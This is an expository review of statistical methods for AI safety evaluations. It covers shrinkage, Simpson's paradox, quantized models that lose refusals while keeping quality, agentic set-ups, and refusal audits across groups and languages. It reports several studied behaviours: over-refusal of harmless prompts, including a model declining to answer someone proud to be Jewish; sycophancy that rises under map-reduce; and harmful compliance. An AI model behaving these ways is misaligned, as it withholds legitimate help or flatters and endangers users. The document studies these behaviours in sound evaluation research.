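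Matching answers by question can recover some of the differences that aggregate scores hide. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fits one statistical model to all the answers, with a separate baseline for each question. In a comparison of six language models, this changed which claims about their ranking were credible, although the paper's first statistical model had the wrong structure.

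Choosing the subgroups in advance keeps the number of tests small and known. Trials of new drugs often check 10 to 30 prespecified subgroups, according to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026). An evaluator who divides the data in hundreds of ways and reports the most striking result has in effect run hundreds of tests. Subgroups that turn up this way are still worth testing on new prompts. For auditors who need to search widely, *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a resampling method by Cherian and Candès that bounds performance for many subgroups at once.

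### Multilevel models

A multilevel model uses the results of all subgroups to improve the estimate for each one. In a simple version, the estimate for subgroup k is

λₖ × (its own rate) + (1 − λₖ) × (the average rate), where λₖ = τ² / (τ² + σₖ²).

Here τ² is the true variance between subgroups and σₖ² is the sampling variance of the subgroup's own rate. Small subgroups have a large sampling variance, so the model pulls their estimated rates further towards the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage or partial pooling.

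For example, suppose the average failure rate is 2% and true rates vary between subgroups with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A subgroup with 3 failures in 50 prompts has a raw rate of 6%. If the analyst calculates the sampling variance from the average rate, the weight on the raw rate, λ, is 0.20 and the estimate is 2.8%. With 30 failures in 500 prompts, the raw rate is the same, but λ is 0.72 and the estimate is 4.9%. Shrinkage reduces the extreme rates that arise by chance in small samples and distort worst-subgroup scores.

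In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested a version of shrinkage that pulls each subgroup's rate towards a prediction based on the subgroup's topic and the model's confidence. They repeatedly drew small samples from large datasets, including ToxiGen, and compared the estimates with the rates in the full data, using 1,000 repetitions. On multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error was about 30% lower on average than for the raw rates. The confidence intervals were about 20% narrower but sometimes slightly overconfident. They were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, and most did so at least 90% of the time. Shrinkage brought little or no benefit where the subgroups were large.

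The UK AI Security Institute has built software for fitting multilevel models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) used it to analyse Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Estimated accuracy was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because there are more than five times as many reasoning questions as coding questions. The multilevel model instead put overall accuracy midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to include both.

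The domain estimates were close to the raw rates, as expected with so much data. The overall estimate changed because the model in effect gives the two domains equal weight. Luettgau and colleagues regard the midpoint as the intuitive answer, but using it means choosing an equal mix of the two domains as the target. Someone who expects mostly reasoning questions would do better with a mix that gives reasoning more weight.

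Their rule for deciding that two results are equivalent is also risky for safety tests. It applies when the narrower of two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. A subgroup with 3 failures in 50 prompts has an interval from about 2% to 16%, which would contain the narrow interval of a large subgroup with a 4% failure rate. The two subgroups would count as equivalent, although the small one's true failure rate could be three times as high.

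Multilevel models can also separate sources of variation. *DEPART* (2026) uses one to estimate how much of the difference in accuracy between languages comes from the language itself, and how much appears only with particular AI models or benchmarks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, analysed 22 language models on three general benchmarks.

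NIST's *New Report*, which announced that work, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On one task, results varied more between questions, and on the other they varied more between a model's repeated answers to the same question. NIST also distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider set is more uncertain, and two models may differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider set. A claim about how safely a model answers Zulu speakers in general needs the larger uncertainty intervals for the wider set.

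The earlier warning about comparing odds ratios from different regressions also applies to multilevel models. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the odds ratio for refusals associated with a Black user identity was 1.52 in a plain logistic regression and 4.19 in a multilevel one.

The main safety risk of shrinkage is that it can mask subgroup failures again. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) notes that the bias should be larger for subgroups that truly differ from the average, which are the ones safety evaluators are looking for. For example, a small language community with a true failure rate of 6% could have a published estimate near 3%. Publishing the raw counts next to the shrunken estimates lets readers see which estimates were pulled towards the average and which subgroups need more prompts.

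## Experiments that change a model or its set-up

Researchers can test a model on the same prompts before and after retraining it, compressing it or putting it inside other software. Using the same prompts rules out a complete reversal, but not masking or heterogeneity. Three studies from 2026 contain large examples of both, and two of them describe their findings as Simpson's paradox.

### Training against one kind of bias

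In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) tested whether training a model against gender bias changes how it treats other groups. They trained three small open models (Mistral 7B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B) on 3,847 BBQ questions about gender. Their method, direct preference optimisation, takes pairs of answers to the same question and adjusts the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Each BBQ question has three options, so it supplied two pairs, each matching the correct answer with one of the wrong ones.

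The team then tested each model on 961 other gender questions and on every BBQ question about nine other attributes. One of the nine, transgender identity, is in BBQ's gender category, but the team left it out of the training. Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, by an average of 14.52 points for Mistral, 7.56 for Llama and 3.69 for Qwen. Those averages count gender twice, once for the training questions and once for the other 961. Without gender, they are 13.0, 5.9 and 3.6 points, so most of the improvement carried over to attributes that the training had not covered.

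On BBQ's physical appearance questions, accuracy moved in one direction on the ambiguous half, where the right answer is "unknown", and in the opposite direction on the disambiguated half, where the passage gives the answer.

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Disambiguated questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% to 77.8% (−11.02) | 47.3% to 72.5% (+25.13) | 68.7% to 75.1% (+6.45) |
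| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% to 43.3% (−14.34) | 68.0% to 88.2% (+20.25) | 62.8% to 65.7% (+2.98) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% to 85.7% (−2.41) | 66.9% to 75.6% (+8.75) | 77.5% to 80.7% (+3.18) |

Paraschou and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, a term they apply to any overall relationship that reverses or disappears when the data are split. Under the stricter definition, accuracy would have to fall on both types of question and still rise overall. Here it fell on one type and rose on the other, and the overall change is close to the plain average of the two. For Llama, that average is (−14.34 + 20.25)/2 = 2.96 points, and the reported change is 2.98. The average hid the harmful effect on one half of the questions. The difference between the two definitions matters because the experiment already used the usual remedy for a strict reversal, which is to test on the same items.

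The overall gain also depends on BBQ's even split between ambiguous and disambiguated questions. If more than 58.5% of the physical appearance questions had been ambiguous, Llama's overall accuracy would have fallen. The threshold is about 70% for Mistral and about 78% for Qwen.

Averaging over attributes hides the losses a second time. On ambiguous questions alone, the average change across attributes was still positive, at 2.81 points for Mistral, 3.68 for Llama and 2.93 for Qwen. But gender itself supplied most of that. Leave it out, and the averages for Mistral and Llama drop to 1.1 and 0.3 points. Llama also lost 5.63 points on sexual orientation and 3.98 on disability. (Qwen's 2.93 seems to rest on a misprint. The starting accuracy given for ambiguous transgender questions, 83.33%, is the figure for all transgender questions, and the other results imply about 96.3%. With that correction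 the average is about 1.8 points.)

Better formatting could also explain Mistral's results. The team told the models to reply with a single letter, and Mistral gave usable answers to 1,471 of the 1,576 physical appearance questions before training and 1,575 after. The accuracy figures leave out unusable answers, so the rates before and after training cover slightly different sets of questions. Ambiguous questions made up 51.5% of the usable answers before training and 50.0% after, which is why Mistral's overall gain of 6.45 points differs slightly from the average of its two changes, 7.06.

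Unusable answers cannot explain the fall. If every unusable answer counts as wrong, Mistral's accuracy on ambiguous questions about appearance still drops by about 7.6 points. Llama and Qwen also lost accuracy, even though they gave usable answers to all 788 of those questions both times.

A stronger objection to the gains is that the models were trained and tested on the same benchmark, so they may have learned the format of BBQ questions rather than anything about fairness. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two. Without a control model trained in the same way on reading questions unrelated to gender, it is unclear whether the gender content of the training caused either the gains or the losses.

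It is also unclear whether the models became more prejudiced. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question means the model picked a person instead of answering "unknown". The study reports accuracy but not BBQ's bias score, which would show how often the chosen person fitted the stereotype. The statistical tests probably also overstate the certainty of the results, because the 788 questions are counted as independent even though BBQ generates its questions from far fewer templates. This matters most for Qwen, whose net loss was only 19 questions.

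A change can also push BBQ's two halves the other way. In an experiment with six larger models, Gringras had each model pass its answer through a chain of review steps. Neutral instructions, such as "read carefully", made little difference. Instructions to look for bias and consider a more cautious answer lowered BBQ accuracy by between 2.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). Accuracy fell only on the disambiguated questions, by 44.0 points for Mistral Large 2. The models had probably switched to "unknown" even though the passage gave the answer. Similar instructions to look for popular misconceptions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by between 0.4 and 18.7 points.

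A model that guesses too often can therefore have the same overall BBQ score as one that declines to answer too often. On physical appearance, the small models seem to have moved towards guessing too often, and the larger ones towards declining too often.

### Compression that preserves quality but not refusals

Many people who run models on their own hardware use quantized versions, which store each of the model's numerical weights in fewer bits. Quantization saves memory and usually does little harm to text quality. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined whether developers can skip safety tests if they find that quality has not declined.

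The study covers 51 combinations of model and compression, using six models with at most about 7 billion weights each. Most use GGUF, a file format that offers several levels of compression, down to about two bits per weight. Eleven use AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that store each weight in four bits. Each version answered 735 prompts testing quality and 468 testing safety. The quality measures included BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how close a text is in meaning to a reference answer.

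Kadadekar calls a version a "hidden danger" if its quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine versions met this definition.

| Model | Compression | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
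| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, about 3 bits | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | +2.39 | −12.27 |

A tenth version, Mistral 7B in two-bit GGUF, just missed the quality limit. It lost 2.12 points of quality, and its refusal rate fell by 11.36 points. Seven of the nine hidden dangers are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. Two more of those 11, both of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as safety, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

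Chance can explain few if any of these falls. The changes in refusal rate are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests about 220 prompts per version. With that many prompts, the 95% margin of error on a difference is at most about 9 points, and even the smallest falls in the table are larger than that.

The 8-point rise in BERTScore probably reflects a change in the length or style of the answers, because a compressed model has lost information and is unlikely to write much better than the original. If so, the quality of the 1B Llama model may have fallen. That would strengthen the advice not to rely on such scores, but it would weaken the claim that refusals collapsed while the model was otherwise intact. A lost refusal also does not always mean a harmful answer, since a damaged model may reply to a dangerous request with something useless.

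The size of the fall also depends on how refusals are counted. The table shows a fall of 68.18 points for a GPTQ version, but under the labels from the study's judge model, Google's Gemma 3, no GPTQ version's refusal rate changed by more than 51.36 points. Under the same labels, no three-bit GGUF version's rate changed by more than 8.18 points, so the three-bit Llama would not have reached the 10-point threshold. Still, none of the ten classifications changed when Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers.

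In all nine cases, the quality score was a poor proxy for refusals. None is a reversal, and they are not quite masking either, because a quality score is not an average that includes refusals. Averaging the refusal results over models or formats would produce masking. The GPTQ losses in the table range from 12 to 68 points, while no GGUF version with four or more bits moved by more than 2.73 points on the judge's labels. Software could explain part of that difference, since the GGUF versions ran in a different program from the AWQ and GPTQ versions.

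Kadadekar also calculated, within each model, the correlation between quality and safety across its compressed versions. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This is weak evidence that the relationship differs between models, because random numbers would produce nearly the same result. If each of six correlations is equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that they all share a sign is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, or about 3%, so on average about 35 of the 36 pairings would have mixed signs. The chance that all 36 would have mixed signs is 32% if the pairings are independent, and higher in practice because many of them use overlapping data.

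Each correlation also rests on only seven versions of a model. Even if the true correlation were 0.5 in all six models, the measured correlations would have mixed signs more than half the time. The result is therefore compatible with no relationship in any model, different relationships in different models, or a moderate positive relationship in all of them. Kadadekar accepts that the individual correlations have little statistical power and treats the nine cases as the decisive evidence. This seems right, because one model that keeps its quality and loses most of its refusals is enough to make the shortcut unsafe.

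A Simpson reversal requires the subgroups to agree with one another and disagree with the combined data. In all 36 pairings, the correlation is positive in some models and negative in others, so none of them can be a Simpson reversal. The combined correlation is bound to disagree with some of the models, whatever its sign. The paper nevertheless describes the mixed signs as a direct instance of Simpson's paradox.

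Kadadekar offers a less laborious alternative to full safety testing, a warning index based on how much the wording of a model's refusals changes after compression. It flagged all ten dangerous or nearly dangerous versions and rated 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low-risk. However, the index was tuned on those same 45 versions, and Kadadekar recommends recalibrating it before using it elsewhere. It also still requires collecting the model's answers to harmful requests, though not labelling them. The study did not test larger models, prompts in other languages or long conversations.

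### One average over four benchmarks

Gringras varied the software around each model while keeping the model itself the same. The main experiment used 2,617 test cases: 817 from TruthfulQA, 800 from BBQ, 500 from XSTest and OR-Bench, and 500 on sycophancy. Six models answered every case in four set-ups, giving 62,808 answers. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2.

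In the first set-up, the model received the question directly. In the second, called ReAct, it reasoned in a loop of up to five rounds. The third added a critic, a second copy of the model that reviewed the answer and could send it back for revision up to twice. The fourth was map-reduce, which splits the task into smaller questions.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, the models gave safe answers 72.8% of the time when answering directly, 72.1% with ReAct, 72.2% with the critic and 65.5% with map-reduce. The 7.3-point drop under map-reduce (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1) means about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 cases. The version that excludes some records has higher rates but the same gap for map-reduce.

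The overall loss of 7.3 points combines large losses on two benchmarks with gains on the other two. The share of safe answers fell from 83.1% to 63.6% on TruthfulQA and by about 8 points on BBQ. It rose by about 5 points on XSTest and OR-Bench combined, and by 2.5 points on the sycophancy test. The two benchmarks with losses made up 62% of the cases. If each benchmark had counted equally, the overall loss would have been about 5 points.

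Even the gain on XSTest and OR-Bench hides a loss on unsafe prompts. Of those 500 prompts, 375 are harmless and 125 are unsafe, so a model can raise its score by refusing fewer prompts of both kinds. A set-up that cut both refusal rates by 20 points would gain 15 points overall from the harmless prompts and lose 5 from the unsafe ones, for a net gain of 10. Something similar seems to have happened under map-reduce. GPT-5.2's over-refusal rate fell from 57.2% to 26.6%, but Llama 4's refusal rate on unsafe prompts also fell, from 88.1% to 62.3%.

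The critic is a clearer case of masking, because its overall effect was close to zero. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences of less than 2 points as practically equivalent, and the critic's effect of −0.6 points met that criterion. But the critic raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 4.3 points and lowered scores on BBQ by 11.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 9.7 points for DeepSeek. In a blog post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), Gringras calls the overall equivalence misleading.

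The effect of map-reduce also varied by model. Scores fell by 15.6 points for Opus, 15.1 for DeepSeek, 8.6 for GPT-5.2 and 6.1 for Mistral, but rose by 0.9 for Llama and 0.7 for Gemini. (One passage of the paper gives a loss of 2.2 points for Gemini, but only the gain of 0.7 fits the overall average.) The average over the six models is of little use to an operator who has already chosen one.

Gringras registered the hypotheses and the analysis in advance, and three of the five directional predictions were wrong, including one that TruthfulQA scores would not change. Publishing those failures makes it less likely that the analysis was fitted to the results. The main weakness is that Gringras built the test software largely with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested and scored highest. Small choices in the software could have favoured Opus over the others, but the main result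 does not depend on Opus, because the other five models lost about 5.6 points on average under map-reduce. (The paper gives 8.0 points without Opus, which does not match its figures for each model.)

A configuration error also limited every set-up to 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) per reply, although the three more complex set-ups were meant to have 2,048. This may have cut some of their answers short. Commercial products use more elaborate versions of these set-ups, with search and other tools, so the exact figures may not apply to those products.

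### Opposite effects on sycophancy

The sycophancy test had the smallest overall change under map-reduce and the widest differences between models. In each case, a user describes themselves or states an opinion, then asks the model to choose between two answers. The model passes if it does not choose the answer that matches the user's views.

| Model | Passed, direct | Passed, map-reduce | Change (points) |
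|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.6% | 45.8% | +3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 19.0% | +13.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All six | 29.2% | 31.8% | +2.5 |

Map-reduce made Opus much more sycophantic, although the last row alone would suggest that it makes models slightly less so. If users' opinions were evenly divided, a model that ignored them would pass about half the time. By that standard, Opus showed almost no sycophancy when asked directly and a good deal under map-reduce.

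Even the small overall gain is doubtful. The scoring program could not read 70.5% of Gemini's answers on this test, and Gringras counted those as failures. Without Gemini, the average gain shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.4 for map-reduce and from 2.3 points to 0.4 for ReAct. Four of the six models did slightly worse with ReAct than without it. The large changes for Opus and Llama do not depend on Gemini.

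Gringras looked for an explanation in the smaller questions that the models wrote under map-reduce. In about a third of cases, these repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Where they did not, map-reduce made the models less sycophantic, with 326 answers changing from failing to passing and 195 changing the other way. Where they did, 161 answers changed from passing to failing and 106 improved. Opus repeated the user's views in half of its cases, more often than any model except DeepSeek (58%), and those two were the only models that did worse under map-reduce. Opus passed 46.0% of the time when its questions left out the user's views, which is close to its direct result, and 18.7% of the time when they included them.

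This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the effect. Gringras had not planned the analysis in advance and used a simple text search to identify the leaks. A leak is also a mediator, since it happens after map-reduce has begun. The cases in which the user's politics leak may be the more political ones, where splitting up the question would have done harm anyway. An experiment that removed the user's views from the smaller questions could show whether the leaks cause the harm.

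### Multiple-choice and open answers

To find out why map-reduce lowered the scores, Gringras ran another experiment that varied the answer format. Five of the six models (all but Gemini) answered 220 questions in two formats, once by choosing from a list of options and once in their own words. They did this both directly and under map-reduce, giving 4,400 answers in total. The questions came from five sources, two of which were not safety tests (a set of factual questions about AI and the general knowledge test MMLU).

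| Test | Multiple choice | Open answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On all three safety tests, the models scored higher when they answered in their own words than in multiple choice, and two of the differences are more than twice the overall effect of map-reduce. The format also affected comparisons between models. On BBQ, the five models scored between 78.3% and 86.7% in multiple choice but at least 97.5% in open answers, so most of the apparent gap between them disappeared. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice but trailed it by 60.0% to 75.0% in open answers. Averaging the two formats would put them almost level, at 58.6% each, and hide each model's clear lead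 in one format.

Lenient grading probably does not fully explain the gaps on the safety tests. An answer key settled the multiple-choice answers, but a judge model graded the open ones and may have been too generous. When a second judge, GPT-5.2, regraded 200 answers, the first appeared about 4 points too lenient overall. Gringras argues that correcting for this would strengthen the finding, but it would lower the scores for open answers and so narrow the gaps. However, the two judges disagreed on only about 2% of the BBQ and TruthfulQA answers and 10% of the sycophancy answers, which is less than the gap in each case. The format also made almost no difference on the AI facts, which is further evidence against a generally lenient judge.

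Multiple choice resembles a program that asks a model to pick from a menu, and open answers resemble a conversation, so neither format is the correct one. The cause of the gap is less clear. Gringras suggests that on BBQ, open answers let models say that they don't have enough information. But BBQ always includes an "unknown" option, so models can also give that answer in multiple choice. Perhaps listing two named people next to that option makes a model more likely to choose one of them.

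The format matters for map-reduce because that set-up tends to lose the list of options. Gringras traced 450 cases and found that the options reached at most 4% of the smaller questions. A modified version that passed the options on recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss in the four models that had lost the most. Opus scored 89.0% directly, 75.0% under ordinary map-reduce and 87.5% with the options restored. GPT-5.2 recovered much less, scoring 82.2%, 67.7% and 73.5% in the same three conditions. Llama lost 5 points under ordinary map-reduce and did slightly worse still with the options restored.

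Gringras concludes that most of the loss comes from the change of format and the rest from damage to the model's reasoning. The modified version of map-reduce is good evidence for this, but another argument is less convincing. In the experiment with 220 questions, map-reduce made almost no difference as long as the format stayed the same, and Gringras takes this to mean that map-reduce has no effect of its own. Yet the main experiment also used multiple choice in both set-ups for TruthfulQA, where the score fell by 19.5 points. If map-reduce loses the answer options, it should have lowered the multiple-choice scores in the smaller experiment too.

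The BBQ results are similarly hard to reconcile. Models did better on BBQ without answer options but worse under map-reduce, which removes them. Gringras argues that under map-reduce a model must still choose a letter at the end, after working on smaller questions that never included the options. That would explain the lower BBQ scores, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the two experiments.

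## Audits across demographic groups and languages

Most comparisons of safety across subgroups test models as developers released them. Researchers give every model the same set of prompts and compare the results by demographic group or language. These audits cover far more models than the experiments described above, and they can show where a gap exists. They reveal much less about its cause, because models from different companies differ in size, training data and safety training all at once. The prompts can also differ from one group to another, so a gap between the results for women and for Muslims could come from the wording of the prompts.

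### Two failure rates in 21 models

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights on XSTest, OR-Bench, ToxiGen and BOLD (7,201 harmless text openings from Wikipedia). They collected over 7 million answers and used Llama 3.3 70B as the main judge. On OR-Bench, over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated across the models (r = −0.032).

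| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a refusal rate gives essentially no information about how a model handles harmful requests. A model can do well on one of the two rates and badly on the other, although Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both and Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both.

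The correlation of −0.032 is weaker evidence, because it depends heavily on Airavata, which refused harmless prompts almost four times as often as the next model. Without Airavata, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.40, which is the familiar trade-off where models that refuse more harmless prompts give fewer harmful replies. With only 21 models, the 95% interval around −0.032 runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so the true correlation could be moderate in either direction. The correlation also changes with the benchmark. On ToxiGen, it is about +0.72 for the same models, or +0.43 without Airavata, meaning that models that refused more harmless statements also tended to give more harmful replies.

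Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 on OR-Bench, but it concerns refusals of toxic prompts rather than unsafe answers to them, so it does not contradict these results.

Al Hasan and Biswas also report that model families behave similarly from one generation to the next, so one model represents its family reasonably well. Their results give this only mixed support. On ToxiGen, over-refusal rose from 6.62% for Llama 2 7B to 17.08% for Llama 3 8B, then fell to 8.61% for Llama 3.1 8B. On OR-Bench, harmful compliance fell from 4.30% for Qwen 1.5 7B to 0.33% for Qwen 2 7B. A buyer who relies on an audit of an earlier generation could therefore badly misjudge a newer model.

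### Rates by the group a prompt mentions

ToxiGen covers 13 groups, so an auditor can compare a model's refusal rate for each group with its average. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of the harmless statements overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. Each group has nearly 10,000 harmless statements, so chance cannot explain gaps of this size. In one example, Llama 3 8B declined to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

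Airavata had the largest gap in harmful compliance. It gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, compared with 4.22% of all toxic prompts. The 8.99% rate was the highest for any group in any model.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude from such figures that models from every family protect racial and religious groups better than disabled people, but their full results do not support so broad a claim. Airavata is the only model whose rate of harmful compliance is clearly highest for prompts about mental disability. In DeepSeek R1 7B, those prompts have the lowest rate, 0.05%, and prompts about Jewish people have the highest, 0.59%. Averaged over all the models in the results, the rate for mental disability is 0.75%, higher than for any other group, but Airavata accounts for most of this difference. Without Airavata, the rate is 0.36%, close to the average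 of 0.34% for all prompts and below the 0.47% for women.

Many of the remaining gaps are a few tenths of a percentage point or less. Each group has roughly 9,500 toxic prompts, so one unsafe answer adds about 0.01 points. Llama 3.1 8B's rates of 0.20% for women and 0.04% for Muslims represent about 19 and 4 unsafe answers. A heterogeneity test across the 13 groups suggests that chance would seldom produce so much variation in this model (p < 0.001), but the test assumes independent answers, and machine-written statements often resemble one another. A second judge put the model's overall rate at 1.12% instead of 0.11%, a change about six times as large as the gap between women and Muslims. Differences of tenths of a point can therefore exceed sampling noise and still be smaller than the disagreement over what counts as unsafe. In the three Qwen 2.5 models, no group accounts for more than about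 three unsafe answers, which is too few to rank the groups.

### Adjusting for toxic prompts

If one group appears in more toxic prompts than another, a model that simply refuses toxic prompts will seem to refuse that group more often. Al Hasan and Biswas corrected for this by standardising each group's refusal rate to the benchmark's overall share of toxic prompts. The correction equals

(toxic share in the group − toxic share overall) × (refusal rate on the group's toxic prompts − refusal rate on its harmless ones).

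If 52% of a group's prompts are toxic, compared with 50% overall, and the model's refusal rate is 50 percentage points higher for toxic prompts than for other prompts, the correction is 0.02 × 50 = 1 percentage point.

The corrections in the audit were similarly small. The audit's text gives a maximum of 1.16 points for Llama 3 8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model. But in the table of results by group, Teuken's largest correction is 0.88 points and no model's exceeds 1.16, so the 2.16 figure is probably a mistake. Little needs correcting in ToxiGen because about half of its prompts are toxic and that share hardly varies between groups.

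The corrections mostly reflect the benchmark's mix of prompts, although Al Hasan and Biswas label positive ones as over-protection. Among models that refuse often, the correction is always positive for physical disability and nearly always negative for Mexicans. This would happen if the benchmark had a few more toxic prompts for physical disability and a few less for Mexicans.

The correction also does not change the gaps in over-refusal, because the over-refusal rate covers only harmless prompts. Llama 3.1 8B's over-refusal rate of 16.32% for Jewish people needs another explanation. The word "Jewish" may itself trigger refusals, or the harmless statements about Jewish people may involve more sensitive subjects. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by changing only the name of the group in each statement.

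### Refusing to describe people in photographs

Swapping is harder with images because an auditor cannot easily change a person's apparent ethnicity without changing other parts of the picture. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) instead gave six models ten computer-generated pictures of people from each of five ethnic groups. They asked ten questions about each picture, ten times each, for a total of 1,000 answers per group from each model.

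| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.8% | 35.4% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 36.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7% | 54.4% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 58.3% |
| Highest of the other four | 1.8% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Average of all six | 20.1% | 15.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% | 16.7% |

Four of the six models answered almost every question and the other two refused between a third and two thirds, so no model's refusal rate was close to the averages of 15% to 20%. Most of the 0% to 65% range that Liao and colleagues report across groups comes from differences between models. Within a single model, the widest gap between two groups is 15.6 percentage points.

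Even that gap is less certain than 1,000 answers per group would suggest, because each group's answers concern only ten pictures. If refusal rates for individual pictures had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 13 points. These gaps are also the widest of ten possible pairs in each model, which makes a large gap by chance more likely. Liao and colleagues report that the gaps persisted when they repeated the test with ten real photographs per group, so it is less likely that a few odd pictures caused them.

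Whether the refusals are failures depends on the question. Six of the ten questions were about things such as a person's appearance, and four called for guesses about character or personality. Refusing to guess someone's personality from a photograph is reasonable, but refusing more often for Asian people is hard to justify. The gaps appeared with both kinds of question.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

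Translated prompts allow a closer comparison, because every subgroup receives what should be the same request. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used MultiJail's 315 prompts in all ten languages to test 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most of the models at four settings that control how random the answers are, which gave 61 combinations of model and settings, which they call configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, and GPT-5.2 graded the roughly 1.9 million answers.

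A low score in Swahili could mean that a model is unsafe in general, that it is weak in Swahili, that the prompts are hard in any language, or that the translations are poor. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these with an extended item response model. They write the log odds that configuration j answers prompt i safely in language L as

αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼ(L)) − (βᵢ + γ(L) + τᵢ(L))].

The first bracket describes the model. θ is its safety in English, and δ is the change in its safety in another language. The second bracket describes the task. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds for all models, and τ is the extra difficulty specific to this prompt in this language. The multiplier α is larger for prompts that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. The team used one safety scale for all kinds of harm, after a factor analysis suggested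 that much the same tendency underlies models' refusals across them.

For example, let α be 1, θ be 2 and β be 0. The model then answers safely 88% of the time in English. If another language adds 0.5 to the difficulty, the rate falls to 82%. If this prompt is harder by another 1 in that language, the rate falls to 62%, and if the model is also weaker by 0.5 there, the rate falls to 50%. An ordinary failure rate would show only the overall drop in safe answers from 88% to 50%.

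The answers alone are not enough to determine how much of such a drop comes from the language as a whole and how much from individual prompts. If all 315 prompts were harder in Swahili by the same amount, the cause could be the language or 315 slightly faulty translations. The team therefore chose 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages and assumed that their τ was close to zero. In simulations, this worked well when translation made some prompts harder and others easier. When translation made half of the prompts harder and none easier, 60% of the chosen prompts were affected, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. The method is therefore better for finding unusual prompts within a language than for measuring how hard the whole language is.

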